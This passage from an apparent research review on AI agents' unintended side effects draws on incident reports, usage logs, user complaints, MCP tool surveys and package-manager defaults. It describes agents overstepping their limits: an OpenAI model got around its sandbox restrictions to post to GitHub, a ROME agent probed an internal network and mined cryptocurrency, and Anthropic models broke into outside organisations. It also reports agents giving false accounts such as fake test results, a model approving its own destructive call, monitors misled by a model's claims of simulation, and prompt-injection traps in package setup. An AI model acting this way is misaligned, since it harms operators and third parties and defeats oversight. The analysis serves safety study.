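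AISI's rate of one run in 12 also can't be compared with Anthropic's first count, which comes to one in about 23,500. Anthropic included every run in which it thought the model could have obtained internet access. It doesn't say how many runs actually had access, and an agent without it can't reach outside systems, however recklessly it behaves.

### A result posted to GitHub

An OpenAI model reached an external system during a research task unrelated to security. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, designed to work for very long periods, working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions and submitted them to GitHub as a pull request.

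OpenAI's sandbox had restrictions to block outside access, and nobody had left a connection open by mistake, but the model circumvented the restrictions after about an hour. Earlier models had stopped working on the pull request when they could not reach GitHub, which is partly why the sandbox had looked closed.

OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting submissions cite it. One of these came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark. These phantoms, in Trofimov and Novikov's sense, were fairly benign because the participants gained a useful technique, but OpenAI could no longer choose when to publish its result.

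OpenAI paused internal access to the model after this and similar incidents. It restored limited access after adding safeguards, including a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause the session.

### Firewall alerts during the training of ROME

ROME is an agent model trained partly by reinforcement learning on tasks in sandboxes on Alibaba's cloud. Its developers describe the training in *Let It Flow* (2025). Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

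The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as an intrusion or a badly configured limit on outgoing traffic. But the violations recurred without a clear pattern. The team then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In the model's logs, they saw the agent start the actions that produced the traffic.

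In one instance, an agent opened a connection to an outside address. It also diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency, which raised the developers' costs. The task prompts contained no instructions to do any of this, and the developers write that it was "not required for task completion".

The matching times and logs are good evidence that the agent's code caused the traffic. The developers' explanation that reinforcement learning produced the behaviour spontaneously has less support, because their account doesn't include the number of episodes or a comparison with the model before this training.

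### How the testers found out

Anthropic discovered its incidents only by searching its old transcripts, about three months after the earliest of the first three and seven months after the one from January. It reached two of the first three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Such incidents are hard to spot, according to Irregular, because the logs of a security test are full of attacks by design, and a monitor that flags attacks will flag almost everything. The incidents are also rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run.

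Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also miss incidents. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its environment was a simulation and this led the monitors to the same conclusion.

At AISI, as at Alibaba, the first sign was unusual outgoing traffic. A network monitor can record where a connection goes regardless of what the agent writes about it. AISI's security team noticed the traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within an hour, but the malicious proposal was already on GitHub. Preventing it would have required limiting outgoing connections. Anthropic likewise believes its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

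### Reports by the organisations involved

Laboratories can document an incident better than most operators because they keep detailed logs and know exactly what instructions they gave. They can also replay a run with one detail changed and compare the results. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check part of its analysis.

Most of the other transcripts remain private. Anthropic has not named the organisations that its models broke into, so outsiders can't ask those organisations what they lost. The laboratories and testers are assessing their own products and procedures, and they choose what to publish. Irregular, which works for the developers, writes that the name clash reveals nothing particularly notable about any model's behaviour, because the real site was so easy to exploit. Anthropic examined its own runs of that exercise and called Opus 4.7's behaviour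 reckless. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to transcripts and staff.

Most of the reports also concern security tests, in which the model is told to attack a system. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely without an instruction to attack. The GitHub post and the ROME traffic are reasons for some caution about this, since neither model had been told to attack anything. However, one model was unreleased and the other was still in training, so these incidents do not show how often released agents behave this way.

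## Usage logs and collections of user reports

To study ordinary use of released agents, developers can sample the requests that their customers' agents make, and researchers can collect the complaints that users post when something goes wrong. The samples look reassuring so far, but the complaints seem alarming.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Thousands of customers use this API to run agents on Claude models. A tool call is a single request from the model to the harness, for example to edit a file, run a command or send a message.

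The researchers could not read customers' data for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify each call from its context, including the developer's standing instructions and the preceding conversation. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval requirement. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

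The first two figures are probably too high. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found one when there was none. For instance, a transcript may contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. Claude also misses some human involvement, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, outside the API traffic.

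Even when a human is involved, they may not check each action. In a separate analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, however, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Unlike case reports, the Claude Code data include the times an agent stopped to ask. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. Requests for missing credentials or access made up 12% of the stops, and requests for approval or confirmation 11%. The PocketOS agent could have stopped for either reason. Nobody knows how many of these pauses prevented harm.

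### From 0.8% to a number of actions

Suppose a company runs 500 agents and each makes 400 tool calls a day. If its agents resemble the average in Anthropic's sample, the number of irreversible actions per day is

$$500 \times 400 \times 0.008 = 1{,}600.$$

An action can be irreversible and still be intended. If the company uses its agents to answer customers' emails, it wanted most of those 1,600 actions done. They may also carry little risk. Claude also scored the calls for risk from 1 to 10, and a group of calls that sent meeting reminders, which can't be unsent, averaged 1.7.

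If one in 1,000 of the company's 1,600 irreversible actions a day is something the operator did not want, the company has 1.6 unwanted irreversible actions a day. If the share is one in 100,000, it has one about every two months. Anthropic did not measure this share. The total number of unintended effects could also exceed 1,600 a day, because reversible actions can cause them too, such as when an agent changes the wrong customer's address and somebody can correct it.

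The share of calls that are irreversible can also be very different from the share of tasks that include an irreversible call. If an agent's every task consists of 49 file edits and then an email to a client, only 2% of its calls are irreversible, but all of its tasks include one. Anthropic warns that its sample gives extra weight to work with many calls, such as repeated file edits. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and Anthropic had no reliable way to group API calls into sessions.

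A developer that owns the whole product can count by session. In a later study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but the study was about whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work, not about side effects.

### Judging a call from its text

Claude had the text of each call and what came before it, but not what happened on the other system, so the 0.8% may be too high. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in its sample took place, and it believes many apparent data thefts were security tests.

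It can also make the figure too low, because a routine-looking command such as the newsletter shop's `pytest` may send mail. Cursor ran into this problem when it built a classifier to review its own agent's actions, so it gave the classifier tools to open files in the workspace.

Small error rates matter a great deal when the thing being counted is rare. Let $p$ be the true share of irreversible calls, $m$ the share of those that the classifier misses, and $f$ the share of reversible calls that it wrongly labels irreversible. The measured share is then

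$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f.$$

Anthropic's post does not give $m$ or $f$ for this label and refers readers to an appendix for the definitions and checks. Results from another of the company's classifiers give some idea of what $m$ and $f$ might be. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a classifier, instead of the user, decides whether an action is allowed. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

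If the irreversibility label had those error rates, the true share would be about 0.48%, and about half of the calls labelled irreversible would be false alarms. If it had no false alarms but missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 1.6%. This is only an illustration, because the two classifiers measure different things, but it suggests reading 0.8% as roughly one in a hundred.

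### What developers record about their own agents

Anthropic also keeps an internal log of incidents in which agents misbehaved. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a code base) from a remote server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. A third agent tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, against a production database. In another example, adapted from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

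All of these actions extended beyond the workspace. The post doesn't give the number of incidents or break them down by severity, so these examples add to the list of known mistakes but don't show how common such mistakes are.

The 52 cases used to test the classifier came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The test could not include overstepping that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on it.

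In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it could treat "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. It thus seems harder to judge whether a user wanted an action than whether the action is reversible, and the study of a million calls reported only on reversibility.

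Records of real use can still reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI says that limited internal use of its long-running model, the one that posted a result to GitHub, exposed new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught.

Outsiders can count only the incidents that developers publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents that an agent found by searching public documents, most of which METR believes occurred during real use. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, and 3 come from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more anonymously. A company that published nothing would have a count of zero, so these counts can't be used to compare how often different companies' agents cause incidents. METR adds that public descriptions often contain too little information to grade an incident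 easily.

### 290 reports about files

Users' complaints give a much worse picture. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" means letting an agent run without asking for approval.) Of these, 205 were issues on GitHub, where users report faults in software. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws.

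The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They sorted the remaining reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack and 83 weaknesses without a demonstrated impact. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, compared the two sets of labels for those 100, and reviewed the agent's output.

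In 68% of the incidents and attacks where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as fake test results or invented recovery steps. Zhong and colleagues call this last group lying, but a user's report can usually show only that the statement was false. Including attacks may have raised the 68% figure, since an attack often works because the agent doesn't notice it.

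Of the cases where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved total or partial permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair.

Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known. This figure probably overstates how often users notice harm, because they can't report damage they haven't discovered. Security researchers reported the 8% of cases in which the affected user never noticed, and most of these involved theft of credentials.

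### Which findings apply outside the file system

Many of the causes have little to do with files and could also lead an agent to send an unwanted email. In 50 reports, the agent understood the task but went beyond it. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. In 38 reports the agent ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of its context when the harness compressed a long session. Approval prompts that show a command without its effects are also a problem, whether the command changes files or sends email.

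The finding that agents often fail to notice harm probably also applies to external effects, which may be even harder for agents to notice than a missing file.

The recovery figures do not apply to external side effects. Easy recoveries often involved restoring a file with `git checkout`, and no equivalent command exists for a delivered message. The figures on users' awareness are also a poor guide, because files are lost from the user's own computer, whereas the recipients of an email usually learn about it before the operator does.

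Zhong and colleagues also found that 42% of the cases involved harm outside the project folder. This mostly means system files, the user's other files and stored secrets. Much of the damage was therefore still on the operator's own machine. They treat databases, cloud services and APIs as a separate problem but suggest that similar protections might work there.

### The missing denominator

A collection of reports has a numerator but no denominator. If agents carry out $N$ tasks, cause harm in a share $q$ of them, and users publicly report a share $r$ of those harms in a way that researchers find, the number of incidents collected is

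$$k = N\,q\,r.$$

Zhong and colleagues collected $k = 158$ reports. Suppose that agents carried out 100 million tasks in the period, a number invented for this example. The collection is then consistent with agents causing harm in about one task in 63,000, if one harm in ten led to a report, or in about one task in 630, if only one in a thousand did.

Even percentages within a collection can mislead, because users are more likely to report dramatic cases. If permanent losses were ten times as likely to reach the collection as repairable ones, the 40% of reports with permanent loss would correspond to about 6% of all harms. Comparisons between products can mislead too. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports and Cursor for 37, but the difference could come from the number of users or from where they complain.

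Anthropic's sample, by contrast, covers a known total of 998,481 calls but doesn't record what the calls did or whether anyone regretted them. Its 0.8% is not directly comparable with the 68%, because it is a share of all calls, most of them routine, and the 68% is a share of reported cases in which something had already gone wrong.

Both studies can therefore be right. Out of a billion calls, 0.8% is eight million irreversible actions. If operators did not want one in 10,000 of those, there would be 800 unwanted actions. That is less than one per million calls, but enough for a collection nearly three times the size of the one on files. The one-in-10,000 rate is again invented; neither study measured it.

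An operator can estimate what share of their agents' irreversible calls are unwanted by taking a random sample of those calls and comparing each with the request that led to it. If a sample of 300 includes no unwanted calls, the true share is probably below 1%, by the rule of thumb that zero cases in $n$ trials puts the 95% upper limit at about $3/n$. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 calls with no unwanted ones. The operator first has to find the irreversible calls, and a search of the log for emails and payments would miss a `pytest` command whose tests trigger either.

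## Surveys of published tools: what they declare and who is asked

Irreversible calls would be easier to find and stop if every tool had a label describing its effects. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has supported such labels since March 2025. Developers list their MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent, in a public registry, so researchers can count how many tools carry the labels and often read the tools' code.

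### The four annotations

An MCP server describes each of its tools by a name, a text for the model to read and a list of arguments. It can add four annotations, as in this invented tool for the newsletter shop:

```json
{
  "name": "send_campaign",
  "description": "Send an email to every subscriber on a list",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": false,
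    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

The developer could have left out all four annotations, because a client (the program that calls the tool) should assume these same values when an annotation is missing. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines the annotations, and a post on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), suggests how a client might use each one.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | If missing, assume | Possible use |
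|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| destructiveHint | The tool may do more than add things | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | True | Distrust what the tool returns |

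"Destructive" has a narrower meaning in MCP than in Kovalenko and Redchych's effect classes. Its opposite in MCP is "additive", and the blog post advises developers to set `destructiveHint` to false for additive operations. Sending an email only adds a message, so a developer could in good faith mark a mail tool as non-destructive.

The server's developer fills in the annotations, and the protocol doesn't check them. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review what use a client could make of a flag it can't trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. According to the blog post, a server can be marked read-only and still delete files, and anyone who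 needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox.

The specification also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. Its wording, "SHOULD", allows exceptions, as the old rule about GET requests did.

### What 98,291 tools declare

Trofimov and Novikov counted the annotations in use. In July 2026 they copied the official registry, which listed 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded about half of these, which run only on the user's own machine, because probing them would have meant running strangers' code. They requested tool lists from the other 9,234. Of these, 4,838 returned lists, containing 98,291 tools in total, and most of the rest could not be reached.

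Annotations appear on 74.0% of the tools, but a single publisher supplies 45.0% of all the tools and sets all four annotations on each one. Among other publishers' tools, 47.2% have no annotations.

Many of the existing labels give no information about risk. `destructiveHint` appears on 65.8% of the tools, but most of those are also marked read-only, and a tool that changes nothing can't be destructive. Only 12.9% of all tools have a `destructiveHint` that applies, whether true or false, and 3.1% are marked destructive. These two figures hardly change when the big publisher is excluded.

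Trofimov and Novikov called none of the tools, so their census can't show whether the labels are accurate. It also doesn't cover servers that run on the user's machine. Afsar drew 400 of those at random for *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) and found that 58.8% of their tools omitted safety annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set. Coverage was lower still in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026), where 325 of 1,856 tools (18%) had annotations. Its sample was 100 GitHub servers, ranked by popularity and screened by hand. The samples differ too much to combine, but outside the one large publisher, about half of tools or more seem to have no label.

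A missing label does no harm if the client then assumes the worst, as it should.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

The model chooses a tool by its description and normally doesn't see its code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, checked whether tools' descriptions match their code. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python, and 17,030 of these had a description.

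For each tool, their program collected the main function, the project's own functions that it calls (up to three layers deep) and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. A Claude model then compared the description with the code twice. One prompt asked whether they were consistent and the other whether they were inconsistent, because a model's answer tends to lean towards the wording of the question. If the answers differed, a third prompt decided between them. On 400 real tools that the researchers also judged by hand, the first prompt alone found only 47% of the mismatches. The second found them all, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were false.

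The full procedure flagged 1,907 tools, which is 11.2% of those with a description and 9.9% of all the tools. The true rate may be a little higher. The 400 tools in the manual check were 200 that the procedure had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and the researchers found 8 false alarms and 5 missed mismatches. If those error rates hold for the whole collection, the number of real mismatches is about

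$$1{,}907 \times \frac{192}{200} + 15{,}123 \times \frac{5}{200} \approx 2{,}210,$$

or 13% of the tools with a description. Five misses are a thin basis for the second term, so this is only a rough correction.

In about a quarter of the mismatches (24.8%), the main fault was an undeclared side effect, meaning a change to stored data or settings, a flow of data to outsiders, or heavy use of resources. These were about 470 tools, or 2.8% of those with a description. One tool was described as converting a local PDF file to text, but it did so by uploading the file to an outside service. The share of mismatches involving undisclosed changes or data flows could be lower than 24.8%, because that figure includes heavy resource use, or higher, because each tool is counted only under its main fault and some tools counted under other faults also act without notice.

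The most common fault, at 35.4%, was a description that included features the code lacked. This is often harmless, but not when the missing feature is a safeguard. According to its description, one tool for a trading exchange asked for the user's explicit approval before placing an order, but its code placed the order immediately. An agent that relied on the description would have had good reason to think the tool was safe to call.

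Shi and colleagues read the code without running it, and they tested the tools' descriptions but not their annotations. Much of the inconsistency probably comes from developers who changed the code and forgot to update the descriptions, and nothing suggests they take more care with the annotations.

### Who asks before a destructive call

Either the host or the server can ask the user before a destructive MCP call runs. The host is the application in which the user works with the agent, and it contains the harness. It can show a prompt before it forwards the call. The server can send a question for the host to show the user, which MCP calls elicitation, but only if the host supports it.

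In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined both sides. They took 1,000 code repositories from the official registry, including the 200 most popular, and had two language models from different companies classify a sample of the tools. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Human annotators checked 60 tools and agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58 of them, but thought a few of the "destructive" actions were reversible or harmless.

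An estimated 90% of destructive tools had no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82 to 95), and most of these also lacked a destructive annotation. The estimate depends heavily on a close reading of 40 repositories, because the search program had flagged only 54 of the 319 destructive tools in them. Those 319 were about a fifth of all tools in the 40 repositories, far more than the 3.1% declared destructive in the census, although the two samples and definitions differ.

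Nearly all the remaining tools (8.9%) required only an argument such as `confirm=true`. The model fills in the arguments, so it can confirm its own call. In one test, a DeepSeek model did so on its first attempt in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested confirmation and without consulting the user.

On the host side, Yao and colleagues traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call in 41 open-source hosts. With default settings, 32 had no approval step. These were 16 of the 25 finished applications, including Cline, Goose and n8n, and all 16 development kits for building agents. The kits' makers generally leave approval to the developer, and 12 of the kits offer a way to add it, so the figure of 32 is less informative about finished products than it seems. Of the other nine applications, seven prompted before ordinary calls, Codex CLI used the annotations to decide, and Qwen Code used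 a classifier. In the 39 hosts other than Codex CLI and Qwen Code, marking a tool as destructive had no effect.

The share of applications that ask for approval is close to an earlier finding. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) found a blocking approval step in 37.2% of MCP applications on GitHub, though they checked only whether the step existed, not whether it was on by default.

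Server and client developers can each give a reason for leaving confirmation to the other. The developers of a server for the mapping program QGIS skip its confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but many clients don't gate them.

Yao and colleagues then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call would run without anyone being asked to approve it. This is close to the share of applications that never prompt (16 of 25, or 64%), because the servers themselves rarely prompt. The 60.7% figure therefore depends on which applications the researchers chose. When they added seven closed-source products, such as Claude Code and Cursor, it fell to 47.5%, about what one would expect if all seven prompted. The researchers took the behaviour of these seven from the products' documentation.

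The percentages are shares of pairs, not of calls or people. An application with a million users has the same weight as one with a thousand, and users can switch prompts on or off. So the 60.7% doesn't mean that 60.7% of destructive calls run without approval.

### What different defaults would change

Yao and colleagues also worked out what would happen to the same pairs under other defaults. The last column of this table covers tools that their search program flagged as possibly destructive but the models then judged not to be destructive.

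| Default | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses the call | User is asked about a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application relays the servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every application prompts unless the tool's annotations mark it read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses to run unless the user answers its question | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

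Relaying servers' questions barely helps because few servers send any. Of the 1,000 repositories, only 19 had tools that by default ask for confirmation before a destructive action. A delete tool that doesn't ask would run the same way whether or not the application relays questions.

Prompting unless a tool is annotated as safe works much better. The application no longer needs anything from the server in order to prompt, so a delete tool with no annotations now produces a prompt. The remaining 5.4% comes from destructive tools annotated as read-only or non-destructive. Some of those annotations may be errors, while others may be accurate under MCP's definition, as with an email tool that only "adds" a message. The search program also missed many tools, and including those raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

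The new default would also prompt users for most harmless tools. Today an application that prompts usually does so for everything, so the user sees a prompt in about 35% of pairs with a destructive tool and 32.5% of pairs with a harmless one. Under the new default, the figures would be about 94% and 82.6%. The prompts would still do little to help the user identify which calls deserve attention, and people who see too many prompts tend to approve them without reading.

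Better labels would lower the second figure without raising the unapproved share. If developers correctly marked their read-only tools, applications could skip the prompts for those tools and still ask before running any unlabelled tool. Each label takes one line, but relying on it is safe only where the operator has reason to trust the server. A stricter application could skip prompts only for tools marked read-only and ignore non-destructive labels, so it would also ask before running the email tool.

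Requiring a user's answer before any destructive tool runs would stop all unapproved calls, but it would also break most of the tools, because most applications don't relay questions to the user. Even if a user approved a call in the application's own prompt, the server would refuse it because it can't detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain human approval, so that servers would refuse only when nobody had been asked.

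### Scripts have no annotations

All these surveys concern tools that an agent calls through MCP. An agent that can run code doesn't need these tools for most services, because a script can use the service's programming library or send requests to its web address. The library's functions carry no MCP annotations, and a user who is prompted before each tool call is not prompted before each line of a script.

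In the incidents involving messages and live systems, the agents worked through `curl`, `git`, `gh`, their own scripts and a browser, as far as the accounts show. None of the requests that caused the incidents seems to have gone through an MCP tool, so even perfect annotations would not have stopped them.

A harness can treat the command line as a tool and ask for approval before each command. But one label then has to cover everything the command line can do. The only safe label is "destructive", so listing a folder gets the same label as emptying a database. Yao and colleagues classified the path of ordinary MCP calls, so their main figures don't show how often a person sees a script before it runs, or whether that person could tell from the command what the script would do.

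Suppose the newsletter shop's mail service offered `send_campaign` as a correctly annotated tool, and the owner used an application that prompts for destructive tools. She would see a prompt if the agent called `send_campaign`. But the newsletter test would still email every customer without a prompt, because it contacts the mail service through `MailClient` instead of the tool. If the application also prompted for shell commands, the prompt would show her only `pytest`.

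## Measurements of packages: install scripts, telemetry and invented names

Even an operator who reads every line of an agent's script sees only part of the code that will run, because the script also imports packages that other people wrote. Suppose the newsletter test stops with the error `No module named 'dotenv'`. The agent will probably install the missing package:

```sh
pip install python-dotenv
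```

An outsider's code can run at four points between this command and the passing test. The command is nearly always harmless, and most operators would approve it without hesitation.

### From the command to the first use

The package manager first works out which packages and versions to fetch, a step called dependency resolution. It sends package names to a registry, the index that stores the packages. Python's standard installer, pip, also sends its own version number, the Python version and the operating system. If a company uses a private package and pip also looks for it in the public registry, anyone who has registered the same name there can supply the code.

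Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested a variant of this attack in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. They had coding agents set up projects whose instructions contained traps. One project's README had an instruction to add a second package server, which held a private package that the project needed. The server also held a fake version 99.0.0 of `pytest`. Because pip takes the highest version it finds on either server, it installed the fake `pytest` along with the private package.

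Code can already run during resolution. A Python package comes either as a wheel, which pip only has to unpack, or as a source distribution, which pip has to build. pip often has to run a source distribution's build code to find out what else the package needs, so even `pip download` can execute that code. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), a dependency from a git repository could contain a settings file that made npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, run another program in place of git, even if the user had disabled install scripts.

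An npm package can include scripts that run during installation with the user's full privileges and can read files and environment variables or use the network. In February 2026 an unauthorised person with a publishing token released a version of the coding agent Cline that had such a script. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that the script silently installed another package for the whole machine, and that the release stayed up for about eight hours. Python wheels have no install scripts, but the build code in a source distribution can do the same things.

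The third moment is import, when Python runs the package's `__init__.py` file and JavaScript runs its `index.js`. In another of Bagmar and Saraf's projects, the package sent the names of the machine's environment variables to the testers as soon as a program imported it. The agents imported it because the prompt told them to verify the setup that way, and then reported that the setup was complete. A Python package can also install a `.pth` file. Python runs the import lines in that file every time it starts, whether or not a program uses the package.

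The last moment is when a program first calls the package's functions or somebody runs its tests. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review of malicious packages, describes one whose test command would have tried to delete every file on the machine. A coding agent might test a package it has just installed, which few people do.

### How common install scripts are

*What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) found install scripts in 2.2% of npm packages, a figure that *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) still relies on. The share may have fallen since 2021, because many packages that used to compile code on the user's machine now come with prebuilt binaries.

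The chance that an installation runs a script is much higher than 2.2%, because one package usually brings in many others. An average npm package implicitly trusts 79 third-party packages. If scripts were spread at random, the chance of at least one among 80 packages would be

$$1 - 0.978^{80} \approx 83\%.$$

They are not spread at random, because many projects share the same few dependencies. The real figure could therefore be well below or above this.

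Most install scripts have an ordinary purpose, such as compiling a module or downloading a browser. The 2021 study searched the scripts for suspicious terms, including `curl` and the name of the system's password file, and found them in 74 packages, only 11 of which were malicious. A guard that blocked every install script with such a term would therefore have blocked mostly harmless ones.

### Current defaults

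npm ran these scripts automatically until July 2026, when version 12 switched them off. The table combines GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) with *install script allowlists* (2026), a comparison of package managers.

| Package manager | What happens to a dependency's install-time code | How to change this |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | npm skips install scripts and refuses packages from git or remote addresses | Approve individual packages |
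| npm 11 and earlier | npm runs install scripts | `--ignore-scripts` disables all of them |
| pnpm 10 and later | pnpm blocks install scripts, and version 11 also reports a failure if a package needs review | Approve individual packages |
| pip | pip runs build code if it chooses a source distribution | `--only-binary :all:` accepts only wheels |
| uv | uv also runs build code for source distributions | `no-build` settings, for all packages or for named ones |

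An agent whose sandbox image contains an older npm still runs every script, whatever the current default is.

Disabling install scripts breaks packages that need to compile or download something during installation. OpenSourceMalware's *npm v12* lists several popular packages, including the browser controller Puppeteer and the password library bcrypt, and predicts that they will stop working until someone approves them. This prediction is too strong for at least one package on the list, core-js, which the proposal behind npm's change, *Make install scripts opt-in*, gives as an example of a package whose script a project can refuse.

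OpenSourceMalware's other prediction, that developers will soon approve scripts by reflex, is more convincing, and an agent could approve them even faster. According to npm's documentation, `npm install-scripts approve --all` approves every script that nobody has reviewed, and an agent with a shell can run it as soon as a build fails. The `confirm=true` argument has the same weakness, because a model can fill it in for itself. An operator can record a refusal for a particular package, which `--all` does not override, but an agent that can edit the project's `package.json` can remove the refusal.

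The new default in npm 12 would have stopped the March 2026 attack on Axios, a very popular JavaScript library. Attackers took over the lead maintainer's account and added a dependency that Axios never imported and whose only function was to run an install script. The default would not have stopped the malware in the PromptMink campaign, described below, because it was in functions that a program called in normal use. In the 2020 review, 56% of malicious packages acted during installation and 43% when a program ran. As more package managers block install scripts, attackers will probably move to code that runs when a package is imported or used.

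### Telemetry

Telemetry, the usage data that software sends to its maker, is usually a trivial side effect, but how much it matters depends on what the data contains.

The web framework Next.js sends its maker, Vercel, the command that the developer ran, the version, the type of machine and how long a build took. This is routine usage data that contains little information about the project. Setting the environment variable `NEXT_TELEMETRY_DISABLED=1` turns this reporting off.

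Microsoft's .NET development kit sends similar data, along with a hash of the current folder's path (a scrambled code from which the path is hard to recover). The one documented exception is that if a developer has built the kit from source and it crashes, the crash report can contain a source file's path in plain text, and paths often include a person's or client's name. Setting `DOTNET_CLI_TELEMETRY_OPTOUT=1` opts out of telemetry.

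CrewAI, a Python library for building agents, sends versions and the number of agents and tasks by default, but not prompts. If the developer sets `share_crew=True`, it also sends task descriptions and the agents' goals. An agent that copies this setting from an example could disclose what its operator is working on. Setting `CREWAI_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=true` turns this telemetry off.

Next.js and .NET print a notice about telemetry the first time they run. When an agent runs them, the notice goes to the model with the rest of the output, and the operator may never see it. Setting the opt-out variables in the harness's environment before the agent starts is safer than relying on the notice, because the commands the agent runs normally inherit them. Each tool has its own variable. Some also respect a shared one, `DO_NOT_TRACK`, but many don't.

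Some of this traffic is useful to the operator. By default, `npm install` sends the registry a list of the project's packages and versions, and npm prints any known vulnerabilities that come back. Bagmar and Saraf had two models each install 20 vulnerable packages through npm. Claude Opus 4.8 relayed the warning to the user every time, but GPT-5.5 did so only once. In the other 19 cases, the package list went to the registry, but the model didn't tell the user about the vulnerabilities.

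Packages that send telemetry are harder to count than packages with install scripts. A package's published description lists its install scripts, but finding telemetry requires running the package and recording its traffic. The 2021 search for `curl` covered only the text of scripts, so it missed anything that a package sends later. The Open Source Security Foundation's Package Analysis project runs packages in a sandbox and records the addresses they contact, but it is designed to detect malware, not to estimate how many ordinary packages send telemetry. When traffic is encrypted, a connection log shows where the data went but not whether it contained a version number or a key.

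### Invented names

An agent can also request a package that does not exist. In the standard study of this, *We Have a Package for You!* (USENIX Security 2025), Spracklen and colleagues gave programming questions to 16 models, all released by mid-2024, and collected 576,000 code samples. According to the summary in *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist. Commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%.

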